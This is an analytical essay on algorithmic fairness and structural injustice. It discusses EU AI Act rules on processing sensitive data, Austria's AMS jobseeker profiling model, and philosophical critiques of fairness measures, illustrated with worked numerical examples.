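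### Sensitive data under Article 4a

A company can't check for ethnic bias without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The restricted categories also include religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally had an exception for companies that develop high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. In July 2026 the EU replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI.

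The law permits the processing of sensitive data to detect and correct bias only as far as the task requires, and only if other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not work. Those processing the data must control who sees it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first. They must also record why they needed it.

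Article 4a permits a company to use the data, but many European employers and banks have never asked about ethnicity, and applicants may refuse to answer. The word "correct" also doesn't establish which corrections are lawful. A bank could use ethnic data to discover that a measure of income understates some borrowers' ability to repay, and then replace the measure for everyone. If it instead gave one ethnic group a lower threshold, Article 4a would cover the processing of the data, but the bank would still have to defend the threshold as positive action under the directive on racial equality.

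## Can structural injustice be captured in a measure?

Few European banks or employers know their applicants' ethnicity, but a public employment service already records its clients' sex, age, citizenship, health and childcare duties. Austria's service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), used all of these in a model that predicted who would find work. Women, carers and people from outside the EU got lower predictions, which critics saw as automated discrimination. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, replied that the scores showed the "harsh reality" of the job market, according to lecture slides by Doris Allhutter, who studied the system. If he was right, an auditor who compared the predictions with the records would have found little wrong, and any injustice would have to lie in something other than inaccurate predictions.

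### Three classes of jobseeker

The AMS began work on the system in 2015, when long-term unemployment was unusually high and its budget was tight. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system worked. The model grouped clients by thirteen characteristics, which also included education, occupation, work history and region. A client's predicted chance was the share of past clients with the same combination who had found lasting work. If 40 out of 200 such clients had found lasting work, the predicted chance was 20%.

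The AMS calculated one chance for the short term and one for the long term, and used them to define three classes.

| Class | Condition | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least a 66% chance of three months' unsubsidised work in the next seven months | Very little, because these clients would find work anyway |
| Medium | Everyone else | Intensive counselling and the full range of courses and wage subsidies |
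| Low | Less than a 25% chance of six months' unsubsidised work in the next two years | Mainly cheaper counselling from an outside organisation |

There were exceptions. Anyone with a job offer went into the high class, and nobody under 25 could fall into the low one. Advisers could also overrule the model. But the AMS planned to concentrate its money on the middle group because it thought that expensive courses did too little for people with poor prospects. Eppel and colleagues call this approach unique internationally. Other countries have mostly used such predictions to find people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

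*Bias does not equal bias* (Paola Lopez, 2021) discusses a published description of the method, which revealed "point deductions" for being a woman. Age, disability, childcare duties and non-EU citizenship could also lower a client's score. Suppose a man has a 40% chance in the long term, and that being a woman, having childcare duties and lacking EU citizenship each cut the odds by a quarter. A woman who is otherwise like him has a 33% chance, one who also has childcare duties has 27%, and one who has childcare duties and lacks EU citizenship has 22%. The first two women stay in the medium class and get the best support the AMS has, while the third falls into the low class. Lopez compares this with Crenshaw's criticism of courts that helped only people with a single disadvantage.

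The model marked women down for their sex, but an auditor who compared women with men could easily have missed this. When Eppel and colleagues reconstructed the classes from older records, they found that the medium class, which received full support, had the highest proportion of women. Women were therefore more likely than men to be in that class.

The AMS tested the system from the end of 2018 and planned to introduce it nationwide in 2021, according to *AMS Algorithm on trial* (Allhutter, Fischer and Mager, 2020). In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it because it saw no sufficient legal basis for the profiling and too few safeguards against advisers simply accepting the model's results. After five years of litigation, the Federal Administrative Court found the system lawful on 1 September 2025 because advisers kept the final decision, according to Eurofound's *Austrian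 Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything in 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million, and that Kopf did not intend to revive the project.

### Accurate about an unequal labour market

Lopez classifies bias in data by asking whether the data deviate systematically from what they are supposed to describe and, if so, whether the deviation comes from a structural inequality.

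Lopez calls a deviation technical bias if its cause is something other than structural inequality. The AMS would have had this problem in 2020, when it wanted to predict people's chances during a pandemic from records made before it. If the deviation comes from a structural inequality, Lopez calls it socio-technical bias. One of her examples is the American health-care software that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. Another is the AMS database, which had only two entries for sex although Austrian law recognises more.

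In societal bias, the records accurately show that women, older people and foreigners find work less easily than others with the same qualifications. A developer can in principle repair the first two kinds of bias by improving the data or changing the target, but Lopez argues that no comparable repair would work for societal bias. Deleting sex from the AMS model would have made its predictions less accurate without changing how employers behave.

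She concludes that the AMS should have used the predictions differently. It could have used the same figures to help the lowest class first. An employer who learns that an applicant has a 20% chance of finding work may treat that as a reason to reject her, while an employment service can treat it as a reason to spend more on her. So most of the unfairness seems to come from how the predictions are used, and an accurate prediction of a woman's prospects need not be a reason to make them worse.

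The predictions also didn't justify the planned use, because the AMS needed to know how much a course would improve someone's chances, and the model predicted only what her chances were. Eppel and colleagues tested whether programmes helped the medium class more than the low class. They sorted people unemployed between 2014 and 2017 into roughly the classes the AMS had planned, matched each person who had entered a programme with up to four similar people who had not, and followed them for five years. Wage subsidies and temporary jobs with public or non-profit employers did more for the low class than for the medium one. Training was not consistently less effective for the low class, though shifting courses run by outside providers towards the medium class might have brought some gain. Matching can't rule out differences missing from the records, such as motivation. Still, the AMS would probably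 have moved money away from the people it helped most, so its plan was doubtful even on grounds of efficiency.

A prediction can harm people directly by classifying them. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, argues that a system can misrepresent people even when it gives them something useful, and that people may come to see themselves in terms of the label. A woman told by an official that she is a low-chance client might apply for fewer jobs.

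The other is that the model can't identify the causes behind its deductions. Lopez reads the deduction for women as the combined bias of recruiters and employers. That bias is probably part of the cause, but a shortage of nurseries or part-time jobs could produce the same figure, and each cause would need a different remedy.

Her definition of structural inequality also has a gap, which she acknowledges. She takes it from anti-discrimination law to avoid relying on a vague idea of fairness. But that law doesn't treat poverty as a protected characteristic, so if poverty distorted someone's records, her scheme would class the distortion as merely technical.

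### Mandy gets her loan

The Austrian case suggests that an auditor has to look beyond the predictions. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) uses Young's account of structural injustice to argue that even the decisions are too narrow a focus.

Her example is Mandy, a badly paid single mother in a fast-growing city. A large technology company has moved in, and its employees are buying up the housing. Mandy's landlord evicts her so he can renovate and charge more. Every other landlord is doing the same, so she applies for a bank loan. The technology company also runs the software that allocates the loans. Under public pressure, it adds a fairness measure to the software, Mandy receives the largest loan on offer, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice.

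Housing is as expensive as before, and Mandy will probably end up with a debt she can't repay. Kasirzadeh argues that nearly all fairness measures compare how a system distributes something, such as loans or correct predictions. The company can satisfy such a measure while still contributing to the process that priced Mandy out. She argues that nobody can tell whether the fair distribution matters morally without also assessing the injustices to which the software contributes. She wants people who work on algorithmic fairness to adopt Young's idea of a shared, forward-looking responsibility.

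Part of Mandy's problem is measurable. Her default would count as a harm in Liu and colleagues' lending model, so an auditor who followed borrowers for a few years would notice that the loans were hurting people like her. An auditor could also use housing data to study the company's effect on rents, but nothing in the loan files would suggest doing so, and the bank would not normally pay for it.

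Kasirzadeh also writes that the decision to give Mandy the loan might be "fully irrelevant". That is plausible if she means its effect on society at large, but the decision matters to Mandy, who may have a home for another year because of it.

Naudts adds that a measure usually covers only the people who apply. A bank might approve equal shares of male and female applicants while most poor women never apply, because they have no deposit or expect a refusal.

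In 2019 Anna Lauren Hoffmann had criticised the field as narrow in a different way. In Green's summary, people who work on algorithmic fairness concentrate on bad actors, on one kind of disadvantage at a time and on a limited set of goods, and so repeat some of the worst habits of anti-discrimination law. The Austrian model illustrates all three problems. No official had to dislike foreign mothers for the system to send them elsewhere. A comparison by sex alone would have hidden how it treated them, and a count of training places would have missed how the label affected a client's standing with her adviser. Since 2019 researchers have done a good deal to address the second problem, with methods such as multicalibration that check many overlapping groups, but checking more groups won't help with the other two.

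### Before the decision and after it

Green accepts most of this criticism and tries to turn it into a programme. He thinks the usual method goes wrong because it examines a single decision in isolation. Reformers then seem able only to adopt a superficially fair algorithm or to reject algorithms and keep things as they are. His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, is to reduce the disparities that exist between people before the decision and the harm that an unfavourable decision does to them.

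Jobseekers are a good example because both reforms can be expressed in numbers. Suppose an employment service labels some clients "low chance" and denies them a course worth €3,000. Of 600 women, 300 will fail to find lasting work, and of 600 men, 200 will. For both sexes, two-thirds of the labels are correct, and the service labels 60% of the people who will fail.

The service then labels 270 women, 180 correctly and 90 wrongly, and 180 men, 120 correctly and 60 wrongly. Among people who would have found work, 30% of the women but 15% of the men lose the course by mistake. ProPublica and Northpointe were divided by the same conflict between measures.

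Now suppose the government opens more nurseries, so that only 240 women fail to find work. Or suppose the service gives people with the label better help of another kind, so that the label costs them €1,000 instead of €3,000.

| | Women wrongly labelled | Men wrongly labelled | Average loss, women who would find work | Average loss, men who would find work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 90 of 300 (30%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | €900 | €450 |
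| More nurseries | 72 of 360 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | €600 | €450 |
| Better help after the label | 90 of 300 (30%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | €300 | €150 |
| Both | 72 of 360 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | €200 | €150 |

Each reform alone cuts the gap in average loss from €450 to €150, and together they cut it to €50. The error rates still differ in every row because the base rates differ. The reforms make it matter less that no decision process can satisfy every measure at once. This is a more exact description than Green's, which presents his approach as an escape from that impossibility.

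Different people are also responsible for the two reforms. An employment service can by itself improve what happens to people after they are labelled, but it can't build nurseries. Until the nurseries open, someone still has to decide who gets the label, and Green's two reforms give no rule for that decision. His account is more useful to a government deciding where to direct its effort than to the official who sets the cut-off.

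### What an explanation can diagnose

Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, try to tell people which of these problems they face. They combine Lopez's categories with Fraser's two kinds of justice, recognition and redistribution, and apply them to explanations of automated decisions. They use Shapley values for the explanations, as Ferrara does in his test.

In their framework, an explanation can reveal two kinds of bias. One is socio-technical bias, such as a form that has no entry for a client's legal gender. She can then complain, sue or demand a correction, because the fault is in the system. The other is societal bias, where the system accurately reflects an unjust situation. She then needs political action or redistribution, which a developer can't supply.

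The distinction is useful because the wrong diagnosis wastes effort. A campaign for better data would not have helped Austrian women whose data were correct. But an explanation seldom provides the diagnosis by itself. Suppose a client learns that her childcare duties lowered her estimated chance of finding work by six points. She would get the same figure whether carers really found work less often or the records merely failed to count the jobs they found. Telling the cases apart requires comparing the records with what happened to carers, which a single client can't do. Fahimi and colleagues concede that the boundary isn't always clear, and that the framework depends on whether anyone provides explanations, what resources the recipients have and how good the techniques are.

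Saying that societal bias can't be fixed within the system also risks giving institutions an excuse, as Kopf's remark about harsh reality shows. The AMS could not have made Austrian employers hire more foreign mothers, but it could have offered those women its best courses without changing the model.

### Forty units of food

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) reply directly to the claim that measures miss structural injustice. They begin by noting that most theories of distributive justice concern what each individual should have, while most fairness measures compare groups, and they ask why a theory about individuals would lead to a test about groups.

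Hertweck and colleagues answer that no real institution achieves its ideal. If one did, there would be nothing left to test. Some people get less than they should, and these shortfalls may affect one group more than another. Hertweck and colleagues call that pattern structural injustice, and they think fairness measures are meant to detect it. An auditor should therefore choose an ideal distribution, check how far individuals fall short of it, and then compare the shortfalls across groups.

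One of their examples shows why the ideal need not be equality. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, and there are 40 units. If the food were shared equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

To add their test for groups, suppose that five of the ten belong to group A and five to group B, and that the two who get nothing both belong to B. The average shortfall is then two units in B and none in A. One such case proves little, because a fair lottery would choose two members of B 22% of the time (10 of the 45 possible pairs). If the same thing happened in five villages in a row, the probability under fair lotteries would be about one in 1,800, and the auditor would have good evidence of a pattern that no single death could reveal.

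This is a convincing account of what group measures can add, but how much they reveal depends on the ideal, and the data can't be used to decide which ideal is right. If the AMS had declared that its best support should go to people with medium chances, an auditor would have found hardly any shortfall, since the foreign mothers in the low class were getting what the plan intended for them. If the ideal had been support according to need, the same records would have shown a large shortfall, concentrated on people with several disadvantages.

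The disagreement with Kasirzadeh is also smaller than it looks. In a footnote, Hertweck and colleagues strongly agree with her that nobody should treat satisfying a measure as proof of justice. They say they use "structural injustice" only for what the data of a decision-making system can show. Young used the term more broadly, and would have wanted to know why there were only 40 units, who owned the fields and who had decided to sell the rest of the harvest. A company that passed the narrower test and announced that it had found no structural injustice would be using the term as Hertweck and colleagues define it, but would mislead almost everyone else.

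### Is fairness a property of an algorithm?

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the debate wrongly treats fairness as a property of algorithms. He is a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and later described the work as an exercise in disillusionment. An algorithm has statistical properties that can be described, he says, but whether people are treated fairly depends on the whole organisation that uses it.

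His evidence includes Kentucky's courts, where the introduction of risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties released more people in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed cities did, though the scores were no more biased than the judges had been. An auditor who studied only the scores would have had no reason to expect this disparity.

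Narayanan also argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still have been jailing people for what they might do, based on scores that defendants could hardly challenge. He takes no position on whether that is just, but objects that the search for disparities has drawn attention away from that question.

His example is hiring software, where measuring fairness may even help a bad product. Vendors often advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers check whether the tools predict job performance. Journalists found that one program gave the same video a much higher score when they added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored applicants at random would satisfy statistical parity. Employers use these tools mainly to hire shop and call-centre workers, and rarely to hire engineers,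 so the burden falls on people with low incomes, and comparing groups within one tool's results could not reveal this.

The charge of "category error" fits audits of scores, but these arguments don't support it more broadly. Auditors can also compare final decisions, made after judges or selectors have responded to the scores, and those comparisons do describe the organisation. When the Commission for Racial Equality investigated a medical school, it found a fault in the school as well as in the program. Narayanan himself thinks that unequal error rates can alert people to a discriminatory system. He objects only to treating equal error rates as a constraint for developers to satisfy.

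He also provides the best evidence for defenders of measures. He credits pressure from the fairness movement with leading Meta to change how it delivered advertisements, Amazon to abandon its hiring program and a British police force to alter a risk tool that marked down people from poor neighbourhoods. He writes that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action. Numbers are easier to get from a central program than from hundreds of separate officials, and critics who gave them up would lose a way to hold institutions to account. In the Austrian dispute, the published deduction for women likewise gave journalists and campaigners something specific to attack. The University of Ottawa's *Rethinking algorithmic bias* goes further and proposes using measured bias as evidence about society, much as Lopez wanted to use the AMS model.

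Other harms need remedies that no one would find by measuring disparities. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often from faulty data and with no chance to appeal, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Explanations and a working appeal process would have helped the accused more than equal error rates. Narayanan observes that institutions resist such protections because they require staff, and saving on staff was a main reason to automate.

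Some disputes are entirely political. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it had chosen for efficiency and cost. An investigation found that a Black resident was less than half as likely as a white one to be covered. The dispute is over how much of the country's history a delivery company should have to correct. Narayanan thinks that researchers can write a fairness definition to produce almost any answer, and that the public has to decide. He warns that people will fiercely resist interventions the public doesn't support, even if the philosophy behind them is good. The Justice Department's attack on Colorado's law in 2026 fits that warning. A measure can still help voters see what they are deciding about.

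### Three fair institutions

Even if every institution chose a good measure and satisfied it, the results might not add up to a just society. The philosopher John Rawls held that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Ulrik Franke pointed out in 2024 that this principle can fail when separate systems each apply it. Suppose one office can give two women either three units of support each, or two to the first and eight to the second. A second office can give them either three each, or eight to the first and two to the second. To protect whoever would do worst, each office chooses equal shares, so both women end up with six units. If both offices had chosen the unequal option, both women would have had ten.

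This is a problem for developers who build the principle into individual programs, but not for Rawls, who meant it for a society's main institutions taken together rather than for every separate allocation. It is also unclear how often inequalities cancel out so neatly. If Collins is right that people who lose at one institution reach the next with worse records, the same woman will usually get the two units both times.

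Equal approval rates can miss structural injustice for that reason. Suppose that a bank, an employer and a letting agency each approve half of group A and half of group B. In A, the three decisions are independent, so one person in eight (0.5³) is refused by all three. In B, all three institutions rely on the same credit record, and the same half of the group is refused every time. Members of both groups receive 1.5 approvals on average, and every institution satisfies statistical parity. But 50% of B has no loan, job or flat, compared with 12.5% of A.

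This injustice can be measured by linking the records of all three institutions, but an auditor who looks at one institution at a time would miss it. Eppel and colleagues did something similar when they combined Austria's social security records with its unemployment register and followed people from a training course into later jobs. With the records linked, a national statistics office could count the people whom all three institutions turn away.

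The count would not show which institution should change. If the employer replaced the credit record with a work test that half of each group passed, regardless of their credit, the share of B refused everywhere would fall from 50% to 25%. The letting agency could achieve the same by checking references instead. Whichever changed would have to pay for its new test, though it had already passed its own audit.
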